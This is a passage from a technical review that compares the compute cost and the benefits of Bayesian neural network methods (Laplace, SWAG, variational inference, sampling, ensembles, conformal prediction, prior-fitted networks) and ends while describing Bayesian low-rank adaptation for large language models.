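1. Calculate H, the matrix of second derivatives of −log[ p(D | θ) p(θ) ] at θ̂. It measures how sharply the fit worsens in each direction.
2. Invert H to get the covariance of a Gaussian centred on θ̂.
3. Draw weights from this Gaussian and average their predictions, or replace the network with a linear approximation and calculate the average directly.

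Suppose the machine works in eight trials out of ten. With a uniform prior, the posterior peaks at a rate of 0.8, where H = 8/0.8² + 2/0.2² = 62.5. The Laplace approximation is therefore a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1/√62.5, or about 0.13. The exact posterior has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12, so the approximation is fairly close, although it gives a 6% probability to success rates above 1. After three successes in three trials, the approximation fails because the posterior peaks at the edge of its range and isn't flat there.

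For a network, H is hard to invert because it is so large. Inversion takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of weights, or about 10²² for ResNet-50. For the linearized version, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* describes an alternative where the number cubed is instead the number of training examples times the number of outputs. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs and 1,000 classes, that product is 1.2 billion, so the alternative takes even more operations.

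Most users therefore simplify H. The crudest simplification keeps only the diagonal. K-FAC, a popular compromise, treats the layers as independent and describes each with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC needs about 4 megabytes of storage instead of 2 terabytes. Calculating the simplified matrix can take as little as one pass through the training data.

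A diagonal approximation can badly understate uncertainty. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference, and each weight has a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of −0.99 between them. The diagonal of H gives each weight the standard deviation it would have if the other were known, which is √(1 − 0.99²), or 0.14. The approximation then gives the difference between the weights a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 2, so any prediction that depends on that difference will look ten times more certain than it should.

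*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* avoids both the giant matrix and the assumption of independence. It linearizes the network and obtains each posterior sample by solving an optimization problem with stochastic gradient descent. This made it possible to apply the linearized Laplace method to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, apparently for the first time without treating some weights as independent. The samples still describe only the region around one trained network.

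SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a Gaussian to weights recorded during extra training. After the network has been trained, the optimizer continues with a fairly large, constant step size, so the weights keep moving around a region of low loss, and SWAG records them at regular intervals. The average of the recorded weights is the Gaussian's mean, the variance of each weight gives the diagonal of its covariance matrix, and the last 20 or so deviations from the average are used to estimate the main correlations. Storing all of this for ResNet-50 takes about 2.3 gigabytes.

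SWAG's extra training may take as long as the original run. Each prediction then needs one forward pass per weight sample, and networks with batch normalization also need new normalization statistics for each sample. SWAG's Gaussian covers only one peak of the posterior, and its width depends partly on the step size, which has nothing to do with the prior or the data.

### Variational inference and dropout

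Variational inference learns the Gaussian during training. In the usual version, each weight has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. For each batch, draw S complete sets of weights, w = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Run the batch through the network once with each set and calculate the loss.
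3. Add a penalty for the KL divergence between the Gaussian and the prior.
4. Adjust every μ and σ by gradient descent.

This maximizes

E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the Gaussian and p the prior. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow or moving too far from the prior.

The model now has twice as many parameters, and each update needs S forward and backward passes, whose intermediate results all take up memory. Özdemir and colleagues tried this on a weather model with more than 200 million parameters. A 40-gigabyte processor had room for only one weather map and two sets of weights, and one pass through the data took about 40 hours. Prediction again needs one pass per sample. The method treats the weights as independent, so it underestimates uncertainty in the same way as the diagonal Laplace approximation, and it usually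 describes only one peak of the posterior.

Monte Carlo dropout is much easier to use. Many networks already use dropout during training to reduce overfitting. Leaving it on at prediction time requires no further training and only one stored network, though each sample still needs its own pass through the network. Gal helped devise the Bayesian interpretation, in which dropout is a form of variational inference that multiplies the weights by random zeros and ones. In the physics discussion he describes it as a "cheap and crude" approximation that may be enough for some applications and not for others. Users commonly fix the dropout rate in advance, so the random switching doesn't weaken as the training data grows. The spread of the predictions then shrinks only if training changes the weights in a way that reduces it.

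### Sampling with small batches

Stochastic-gradient MCMC replaces the gradient over the full data set with one from a small batch. The simplest version, Langevin dynamics, updates the weights by

θ ← θ + (η/2) [ ∇ log p(θ) + (N/B) Σ ∇ log p(y_i | x_i, θ) ] + √η ε

where the sum runs over a batch of B examples from the N in the training set, η is the step size and ε is Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this would be ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. With it, the weights keep moving, and the computer saves a copy from time to time. A step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, and every saved copy is a full network that must make its own predictions.

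The batch gradient is correct on average, but it adds its own noise. The variance of this gradient noise is proportional to η², where η is the step size, while that of the deliberately added noise is proportional to η. Smaller steps therefore make the gradient noise relatively less important, but they also make the chain explore more slowly.

Sommer and colleagues measured the resulting bias on ten-dimensional distributions for which they knew the right answer. They added noise larger than the true gradient and stronger in some directions than others. On one stretched Gaussian, a full-data sampler had a squared bias of 0.0001 (relative to the variance of the quantity they measured). With correlated noise, Langevin dynamics had 0.19 and a sampler with momentum had 0.24. Their own rescaled method reduced the bias to 0.055, still several hundred times the full-data figure, although the test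 conditions were harsh.

### Is the last layer enough?

A classifier's last layer is a linear model whose inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. Many methods put a posterior on this layer alone. With 2,048 features and ten classes, the layer has 20,480 weights, and their full covariance takes about 0.8 gigabytes. With 1,000 classes it would take 8.4 terabytes, so large classifiers still need simplifications. Prediction takes little compute because the earlier layers run once for each input and only the last layer is recomputed for every sample. Subnetwork methods put a posterior on a subset of weights from anywhere in the network and hold the rest fixed.

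The obvious drawback is that a last-layer posterior contains no uncertainty about the features. If all of them ignore some unfamiliar object in an image, no setting of the last layer will react to it. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, tested how much this matters. They used the linear approximation

f̃(x) = f(x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

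where J(x) describes how strongly the output responds to each weight. One version let all the weights vary and the other only those in the last layer.

For networks with random weights, they calculated the evidence for both versions in the limit as the layers and the data set grow together. The full version had an advantage only when there were far more training examples than units in a layer. This is common in practice. For example, ImageNet has 1.28 million photographs, and ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 features. But in experiments with small networks, the advantage disappeared after training.

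Wilson and colleagues then compared run times and performance for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The final column gives the AUC for using mutual information to separate correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from images in CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

| Method | Run time | Memory | Log score | AUC, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, linearized | 34 s | 10.5 GB | −0.243 | 0.90 |
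| Last-layer Laplace with K-FAC | 58 s | 11.7 GB | −0.272 | 0.89 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 min 4 s | 11.4 GB | −0.266 | 0.88 |
| All weights, linearized | 7 min 36 s | 22.0 GB | −0.240 | 0.91 |
| Paulin's sampler, one chain | 1 h 14 min | 17.0 GB | −0.249 | 0.82 |
| SWAG | 5 h 7 min | 15.1 GB | −1.563 | 0.50 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 47 h 50 min | 14.2 GB | −0.239 | 0.92 |

If the ensemble's ten networks took equally long, each took about 4 hours and 47 minutes. Sampling the last layer added 34 seconds, or 0.2%, and did almost as well as letting all the weights vary. On a version of the language model GPT-2 trained to classify film reviews, the last-layer method took 16 minutes and used 21 gigabytes of memory, while the full version took 2.5 hours and used 71 gigabytes. The last-layer method's AUC for picking out wrong answers was 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the full version, a difference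 within the variation between runs.

SWAG's poor result is probably due to its settings, because Wilson and colleagues used a step size a hundred times that of ordinary training. On photographs of house numbers, where they kept the ordinary step size, its log score was close to those of the other methods. The log scores in the table also leave out any improvement in the ensemble's mean prediction, because for every method Wilson and colleagues kept the original network's prediction as the mean. They used only the method's estimate of the spread, which they rescaled on held-out images.

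Varying only the last layer's weights did not always work as well as varying all of them. For a small network trained on pictures of clothing, the variance of the predictions separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 when all the weights varied. More importantly, both versions are linear approximations around one solution, so the test shows only that the last layer loses little relative to another approximation. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a last-layer method performed about as well as a Bayesian network that wasn't linearized. But in the study of rodent sleep, last-layer Laplace was no better than a point estimate.

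### Has sampling become affordable?

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling is no longer too slow. They write that once training has found a good starting point for each chain, sampling takes about as long as that training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. Recent samplers start from trained networks, run many chains in parallel, and omit HMC's accept-or-reject correction, which would reject nearly every step in very high dimensions. Sommer and Rügamer think the slight bias from omitting it does less harm than a chain that hardly moves.

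Their timing evidence comes from a tiny network that predicts the noise made by an aerofoil, with three hidden layers of 16 units and fewer than 700 parameters. One chain of 1,000 samples matched the log score of an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time on the same ten processor cores. An earlier benchmark they cite, *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025), also mostly used layers of 16 units. Their examples of larger models, with 11 million to 218 million sampled parameters, compare prediction quality but don't include run times.

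Wilson and colleagues' timings partly fill this gap. Paulin's sampler took 1 hour and 14 minutes on ResNet-50, about a quarter of the time needed to train one network, which supports the claim about speed. Its uncertainty estimates were less useful for detecting unfamiliar images than those from the 34-second last-layer method. Wilson and colleagues ran only one chain, with settings taken from the paper that introduced the sampler, so several chains or different settings might have given better results.

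Each chain requires a trained network, and sampling then takes about as much computing again as the training. Ten chains therefore take about twice as much computing as an ensemble of ten networks and about 20 times as much as a point estimate.

Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network on a realistic compute budget, and they describe sampling as an approximate method too. The compute needed for samples that can stand in for the exact posterior therefore hasn't fallen nearly as much as the compute needed for a useful set of samples.

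They also admit that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, even in parallel. Ten chains of 1,000 samples each, as in the aerofoil experiment, require 10,000 passes for each input. With ten processor cores, each core would still make 1,000 passes. Loading the samples takes extra time if they don't all fit in memory. Sommer and Rügamer call prediction the main practical bottleneck once sampling is efficient.

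### Using fewer samples

A common way to reduce the number of samples is thinning, which keeps only, say, every hundredth one. Sommer and Rügamer object that this discards samples regardless of how useful they are. They would save nearly all the samples on disk, then distil them into a smaller set that gives similar or better predictions. This could mean choosing a few samples and weighting them so that their average matches the average of the full set, or training a second model to generate good weights. They present this as a direction for research and report no measurements yet of how far it could reduce the resources needed.

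Another option is to draw fewer samples. *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Sommer, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary ensemble and tests whether sampling improves on it. The test uses an e-value, which starts at 1 and tends to grow as evidence builds against a hypothesis, here that sampling brings no improvement. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Researchers can therefore check the result as often as they like and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Often only a fraction of the planned sampling was necessary.

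A similar idea can reduce computation at prediction time. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, October 2026) proposes drawing samples for each input only until the most probable class is clear. As samples arrive, the method updates an interval around each class's average probability. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true averages throughout sampling. Sampling stops when the leading class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit. This took 13 samples in a simulated example with a clear favourite, but 400 were not enough in another simulated example where the two leading classes had average probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44.

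Denoodt and Hess tested the method on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, using a ResNet-18 with a diagonal Laplace approximation and a limit of 200 samples per image. They compared the chosen labels with those from a separate average of 1,000 samples.

| Samples per image | Time per image | Agreement on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.125 s | 98.4% |
| 136 | 0.566 s | 99.8% |
| Adaptive, 48.6 on average | 0.253 s | 99.8% |
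| 200 | 0.813 s | 99.8% |

The adaptive method was 2.24 times as fast as using the smallest fixed number of samples that gave the same agreement. Half of the images needed 24 samples or fewer, while about a tenth were still undecided at the limit. The method still took about 60 times as long as one pass through the network.

This experiment tested only the choice of a label, which is usually easier than estimating every probability accurately. The guarantee also covers only the error from using a finite number of samples, not the error from the diagonal Laplace approximation, which may be far from the posterior. Denoodt and Hess chose a prior so narrow that no weight could have a standard deviation above 0.0018. The trained network alone might therefore choose the same labels for most images, but they didn't report that comparison.

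*Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) avoids sampling at prediction time. It passes a mean and a variance from layer to layer instead of repeating the calculation with many random weights. If the weights are independent Gaussians with means μ_i and variances σ_i², the weighted sum of inputs x_i has mean Σ μ_i x_i and variance Σ σ_i² x_i². These formulas are exact for the first sum, but the nonlinear functions and the correlations between units require approximations after that.

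### Parallel processors and special chips

Özdemir and colleagues split the sampling of weights in variational inference among several processors. Every processor receives the same batch, draws its own weights and calculates a gradient, and the processors then average their gradients. They measured efficiency by increasing the number of samples in proportion to the number of processors, so perfect efficiency would leave the run time unchanged. Efficiency was nearly perfect for a small image classifier on up to 16 processors. For the weather model, it stayed above 90% on up to four processors and fell to 80% on eight. For a very small network, it declined sharply beyond four processors because communication took up too much of the time.

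This makes larger Bayesian models possible but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing. Eight processors could train the weather model with 16 samples, while one had room for only two. Özdemir and colleagues didn't train the weather model to completion, so the experiment doesn't show whether its forecasts or uncertainty estimates would justify the computing required.

Special hardware can reduce the energy each sample needs, which matters for battery-powered devices. In *A 185 TOPS/W/mm² Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG*, Enciso, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a chip designed for search-and-rescue drones. They estimate that on conventional hardware, each sampling pass takes about 6.2 times as much energy per operation as an ordinary network, because the hardware must generate a random number for every weight and move it through memory. Twenty passes would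 therefore take about 124 times as much.

Their chip generates the random numbers next to the stored weights. Each generator has 16 tiny transistors, which the chip sets to random states once. To produce a number, the chip selects eight of them and adds up their currents. The sums from the 12,870 possible selections roughly follow a bell curve. Resetting the transistors for every number would wear them out within about 30 hours of continuous use, even with generous assumptions about their durability. Generating a random number takes 640 attojoules (640 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), a 560-fold improvement on the best earlier generators. The energy saving for a whole prediction is smaller, because the chip calculates the part that depends on the mean weights only once but must repeat the random part for every sample.

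## Can cheaper methods deliver the same benefits?

Methods that need less computation can provide most of the accuracy and calibration gains of approximate posteriors. On data similar to the training data, an ensemble of ten ordinary networks does at least as well as an ensemble of ten Bayesian ones, and a single larger network can match a small ensemble when trained on plenty of data. On small tabular datasets, a network trained on simulated examples gives nearly Bayesian predictions within seconds, without a posterior over its own weights. These methods do less for interpretability, and none of them guarantees reliable probabilities when new data differ from the training data.

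### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks. Ten networks take ten times as much computing as one, both to train and to run, but they can train in parallel, and nobody has to tune a sampler or check whether chains have converged. Ensembles improve accuracy and log scores, and they keep much of that advantage under natural distribution shifts. The heatmap experiments of Bykov and colleagues also worked best with an ensemble, so ensembles can help with interpretability in the same limited way as a posterior.

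Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, think ensembles approximate Bayesian inference, although researchers first presented them as a non-Bayesian competitor that outperformed Bayesian methods. They recall people at a 2019 workshop on Bayesian deep learning asking why there wasn't simply a workshop on ensembles. Averaging over a posterior means approximating an integral, and users usually have enough compute for only 10 to 100 settings of the weights. Those settings should fit the data well and make different predictions. Samples from around a single solution predict nearly the same thing, so each extra one adds little, whereas separately trained networks usually reach different solutions.

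On a simple regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov compared ensembles and variational inference with 5,000 samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Adding ensemble members brought the predictions much closer to HMC's, but drawing more samples from variational inference hardly helped. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, ensembles agreed with HMC much better than variational inference did, and about as well as small-batch samplers. Critics object that an ensemble doesn't converge to the exact posterior however many members it has. Wilson and Izmailov reply that Laplace approximations and variational inference don't either, yet people still call them Bayesian.

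Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out what an ensemble converges to instead. With idealized gradient descent, the chance that a network ends at a particular minimum of the loss is the chance that its starting weights lead there. Suppose 80% of starting points lead to minimum A and 20% to minimum B, while the posterior gives the area around A a probability of only 30%. Even a huge ensemble would give A a weight of 80%. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense".

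Wild and colleagues prove that adding a prior and the right amount of random noise to training makes an ensemble's networks converge to the posterior, given unlimited time. In practice this made no consistent difference. On eight regression problems, plain ensembles had the best log score on three, the noisy version on three, and a version whose members also repel one another on two. They explain that a network's loss has far more minima than an ensemble has members. Each member settles near one minimum, and the noise rarely moves it to another.

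Both arguments can be right. Ten trained networks may predict much as ten well-chosen posterior samples would, even though ten thousand networks would converge on a distribution other than the posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends calling ensembles Bayesian in another way, by letting the data determine the prior. Many more methods count as Bayesian by that standard. For the machine that worked in three trials out of three, the prior that makes the data most probable is certainty that the machine never fails, and the resulting forecast is the same as the maximum-likelihood one.

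### Adding a posterior to each member

If plain ensembles ignore the uncertainty around each solution, including it should improve them. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this on photographs, sentences from film reviews and the energies of molecules. They trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and data, fitted approximate posteriors around every network, and combined the networks in groups of up to 20. The table shows the average rank of five methods by log score on familiar data, where 1 is the best possible. Weight averaging is SWAG without its Gaussian.

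| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Weight averaging | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace, reshaped to be non-Gaussian | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

A posterior helped a single network a great deal, but ensembles of ten or more networks did best without one. Drawing more posterior samples didn't change this. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, narrowing the posteriors improved the Bayesian ensembles in almost every case, which suggests that the posteriors had been too wide. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each posterior for a single network. In an ensemble, disagreement between the networks adds uncertainty, which can make the averaged prediction underconfident. With SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width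 beat both the plain ensemble and the original Bayesian one, so a posterior tuned for the whole ensemble might still help.

The Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but large ones had worse log scores on familiar data. SWAG also needs far more memory. Jordahn and colleagues recommend plain ensembles when there is memory to store enough networks, and suggest last-layer Laplace when there is room for only a few.

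### One larger network

The computing used for an ensemble could instead be used for one larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) compared small ensembles with a large collection of single image classifiers, 137 trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly the same squared error, both on familiar photographs and on a newly collected test set. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same photographs, and their improvements on familiar photographs had a correlation of 0.81.

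A single network's accuracy on photographs from a new source is closely related to its accuracy on familiar ones, and the ensembles followed the same relationship. They were more accurate than their members on the new photographs, but no more accurate than a single network that matched them on familiar ones. Log scores showed the same pattern. In these tests, ensembles were therefore more robust because they were better classifiers in general, not because averaging gives special protection against changes in the data.

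Abe and colleagues also examined whether disagreement between ensemble members shows that an input is unfamiliar. They measured uncertainty by 1 − Σ p(y)², which, like entropy, splits into disagreement and the members' average uncertainty. For example, if two members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the total uncertainty of 0.42 splits into 0.08 from disagreement and 0.34 from average uncertainty. Disagreement was higher on photographs from new sources. But among photographs on which the individual members were equally uncertain, it was almost the same for familiar and new sources, so it added little information beyond a single network's own uncertainty. With exact Bayesian inference, disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs even after adjusting for the members' uncertainty, so Abe and colleagues warn against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

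They concede that it isn't always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble, and that ensembling is a reliable way to improve whatever network one has. A larger network is also a poor substitute when data run out. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on just 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), without limiting the computing. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. A penalty on large weights about 30 times the usual strength fixed this, and the loss then followed

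loss ≈ 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A single model could therefore approach a loss of 3.43 but not beat it, however large it became. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already had a lower loss than that, and the projected limit for a very large ensemble was 3.34.

Training each member for longer with a weaker penalty lowered the projected limit to 3.27. Those members overfit more, which makes them worse individually but may lead them to learn different things from the same text. At a loss of 3.27, the model gives the correct token about 17% more probability (as a geometric mean) than at 3.43. These limits are extrapolations from small models, but the three-member result is a direct measurement.

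Kim and colleagues also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took no more computing to run than any other model its size, though the eight models still had to be trained first. The experiment supports the Bayesian expectation that averaging matters most when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters. But the ensemble's models were trained in the ordinary way, and the researchers averaged the logarithms of their probabilities, whereas Bayesian model averaging uses the probabilities themselves.

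### Correcting the probabilities after training

If the only problem is overconfidence on familiar data, there is a much cheaper remedy. Temperature scaling, which Gillis and Trappenberg list as the baseline for calibration after training, divides a network's logits z by a constant T:

p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides the network's logits by a constant T. The engineer chooses the T with the best log score on held-out examples, which takes seconds, and each prediction still needs only one pass through the network. If two classes have logits of 4 and 0, the leading class has a probability of 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

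Temperature scaling adjusts every prediction with the same constant, T, so it can't separate easy cases from hard ones. Suppose a network assigns 90% confidence to every case, but is right in all of the easy half and only 60% of the hard half. Temperature scaling lowers the confidence to 80% for every case, which is calibrated on average but doesn't show which cases to check. An ensemble can do better if its members disagree more on the hard cases. When the data shift, the mix of easy and hard cases changes, and the old T may no longer fit. Temperature scaling barely helped on the shifted groups in the rodent sleep study.

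Conformal prediction instead guarantees intervals, or sets of labels, that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Take a model of house prices whose errors on nine held-out houses, in thousands of euros and sorted by size, are

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 15

If the new house is exchangeable with these nine, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of not being the largest, so an interval of €15,000 either side of the prediction contains the true price with at least 90% probability. For 80%, the interval is €11,000 either side. In general, with n held-out errors ranked from smallest to largest and a target coverage of 1 − α, the half-width is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

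Conformal prediction requires no prior and works for any model, although a poor model gets wide intervals. A Bayesian interval has no comparable guarantee when the model is misspecified. But the conformal guarantee is an average over houses. If castles made up a tenth of the market, a method could miss every castle and still reach 90% coverage by covering every other house. The basic version also gives every house an interval of the same width. Dividing each error by an estimate of the model's uncertainty before ranking makes the intervals wider where that uncertainty is higher. The estimate can come from an ensemble or a posterior, so conformal prediction can complement a Bayesian method as well as replace it.

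Papamarkou and colleagues rightly object that conformal prediction assumes exchangeable data. If the model's errors double in a new city, an interval of €15,000 either side would cover only six of the nine houses in the example. A Bayesian model can allow for this if it correctly represents how prices change over time or between cities. The usual Bayesian neural network doesn't, because its likelihood treats the examples as independent once their inputs are known. In the engineering tests, the variational network's intervals were far too narrow under severe shift. The objection is therefore a reason to use Bayesian models of dependent data, but not to put a posterior over the weights of an ordinary classifier.

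### Learning to predict from simulated data

Prior-fitted networks make Bayesian predictions without computing a posterior for each new data set. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced them. Training repeats four steps, usually millions of times:

1. Draw a process from the prior, for example by choosing random weights for a small neural network.
2. Use the process to generate an artificial data set, and hide some of the labels.
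3. Give a transformer the labelled examples and the inputs of the others, and have it output probabilities for the hidden labels.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to improve its log score.

Suppose the prior is a uniform distribution over a machine's success rate, and each artificial data set contains four trials with the last one hidden. Among simulated machines that worked in the first three trials, 80% also work in the fourth. Answering 0.8 therefore gives the best log score, and this is also the posterior predictive probability from Bayes' rule. The transformer learns to give that answer without representing a distribution over success rates. After training, it takes a real data set as input and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without updating its weights.

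Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) show in *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* that the original design can't count identical examples, so it can't tell three heads in a row from a much longer run. A later version works around this by adding random noise to the inputs.

The best-known prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million artificial tables for two weeks, using eight consumer graphics cards. Each table came from a random causal graph, in which some variables determine others through small neural networks, decision trees and noise. The researchers tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the classification tasks, it performed better in 2.8 seconds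 than an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

On a scale where 0 is the worst result on a data set and 1 the best, TabPFN with default settings averaged 0.939 for classification, and CatBoost, the strongest earlier method, averaged 0.752. With tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. CatBoost still did better on some data sets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the newest version leads TabArena, a standard benchmark for tabular data. The advantage is less clear in medicine, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports a tie.

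Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, checked how close a prior-fitted network's predictions come to the Bayesian answer. Their prior generated labels with a random network with two hidden layers of 16 units, which is simple enough for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to provide a reference. MCMC with 24 chains per data set gave slightly better log scores than the prior-fitted network, and the gap was largest for data sets of a size that was rare in training. Nobody can run this check for the far more complicated priors used to train the best models.

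These results support the claim by Bayesian advocates that averaging over a carefully designed prior would work, since TabPFN predicts well on small data sets by approximating such an average. But they weaken the case for a posterior over the network's weights, because TabPFN predicts with a single fixed setting of them. Hülskamp and colleagues measured how much such a posterior helps. In small versions of TabICLv2, another prior-fitted network for tables, separately trained copies chose different labels in 7.6% of cases even after extensive training. Across versions of several sizes, averaging four or eight copies improved log scores by 1.7% to 3.1%. A variational posterior improved them by 0.2% to 2.5% on tables of the sizes seen in training, with no improvement on larger ones. MCMC around each ensemble member added at most 0.42% to the ensemble's gain.

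An ensemble is also practical to train here. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight full-size copies of TabICLv2, each for 27.5% of the official model's training steps. Together they performed about as well as the official model. They took 2.2 times as many steps in total, but because they trained in parallel, they finished in about 37% of the official training time.

Prior-fitted networks have to process the training table before they can predict, which makes them slower than a small trained model unless the user stores the intermediate results. For a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, storing them cut TabPFN's prediction time on an ordinary processor from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that other methods commonly perform better on large data sets, and they expect non-Bayesian training to remain better suited to problems such as language modelling. A prior-fitted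 network also can't correct a prior that leaves out the process that generated the real data.

It doesn't show the user any parameters either, so it loses the main interpretive benefit of a Bayesian regression. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) recovered that benefit for some standard statistical models. They trained a transformer on simulated pairs of parameters and data, so that it could produce samples from the posterior over the parameters for a new data set. The samples closely resembled those from HMC and were better than those from several kinds of variational inference.

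### Does ordinary training already favour the posterior's choices?

A point estimate may already have some of the advantages of Bayesian inference. Suppose two groups of weight settings fit the data equally well, and one takes up nine times as much of the weight space as the other. With a flat prior, the larger group has 90% of the posterior probability. If ordinary training from random starting points also reaches each group in proportion to its size, it will end in the larger group 90% of the time.

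There is some evidence that training behaves like this. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) estimated how often stochastic gradient descent arrived at particular functions that fit the training data, and found that these frequencies correlated strongly with the functions' posterior probabilities. Jordahn and colleagues cite Mandt and colleagues (2017), who show that the weights visited during training with a constant step size, such as those that SWAG records, can be treated as samples from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

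The match isn't guaranteed, because the theorem of Wild and colleagues shows that the outcome depends on where training starts, which need not be related to the prior or the likelihood. But if the tendency is general, it helps explain why a network with more weights than training examples can generalize well without any explicit Bayesian method. A posterior would then also help less in choosing a good solution.

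Training a network once doesn't average over solutions. If a large group of solutions makes one prediction and a smaller group makes another, a single run will probably produce a network from the larger group, with no sign that the smaller group disagrees. Training again from new starting points can reveal the disagreement, and averaging the resulting networks' predictions gives a deep ensemble.

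## Is Bayesian inference worth its cost in large language models?

Bayesian methods can sharply reduce the overconfidence of a language model fine-tuned on little data, but temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, provides most of that improvement on ordinary classification tasks. Bayesian methods have a clearer advantage when labelled examples are scarce. There is still little evidence that they help with open-ended writing, where many answers are acceptable.

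### Why size and free text change the question

The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model with freely available weights, has 405 billion parameters. The simplest Gaussian approximation stores one extra number per parameter, which would take another 1.6 terabytes. A deep ensemble of ten models would need ten training runs of this size, and few organizations can afford even one.

The benefits are also less obvious at this scale. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) point out that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection, uses so much data that a posterior may add little, and that large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated. They see more promise in fine-tuning, when developers train the model further on a particular task or to follow instructions, because it uses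 far less data, tends to make models overconfident, and takes so little computing that adding some is practical. Part of their evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which is much older than today's models.

With free text, it also matters whether the uncertainty is about the next token, the meaning of the reply or the model's parameters. A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia might start its reply with "Canberra" or "The", each with a probability of 50%. There is then 1 bit of uncertainty about the next token, but none about the meaning if both replies go on to name Canberra. If some replies name Canberra and others Sydney, the meaning is uncertain too. Uncertainty about the parameters concerns whether other parameters that fit the training data equally well would produce different replies.

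Even answers that differ in meaning don't always indicate missing information. If a user asks for any city in Australia, a model that could name them all can give a different answer each time.

### A posterior over a small adapter

Much recent work makes the problem smaller with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method of fine-tuning. Take a layer whose weight matrix W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. The Bayesian version works as follows:

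1. Freeze W₀ at its pretrained values.
2. Add the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they have 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as W₀.
3. Start B at zero, so that the model initially behaves as before, and train A and B on examples of the new task.
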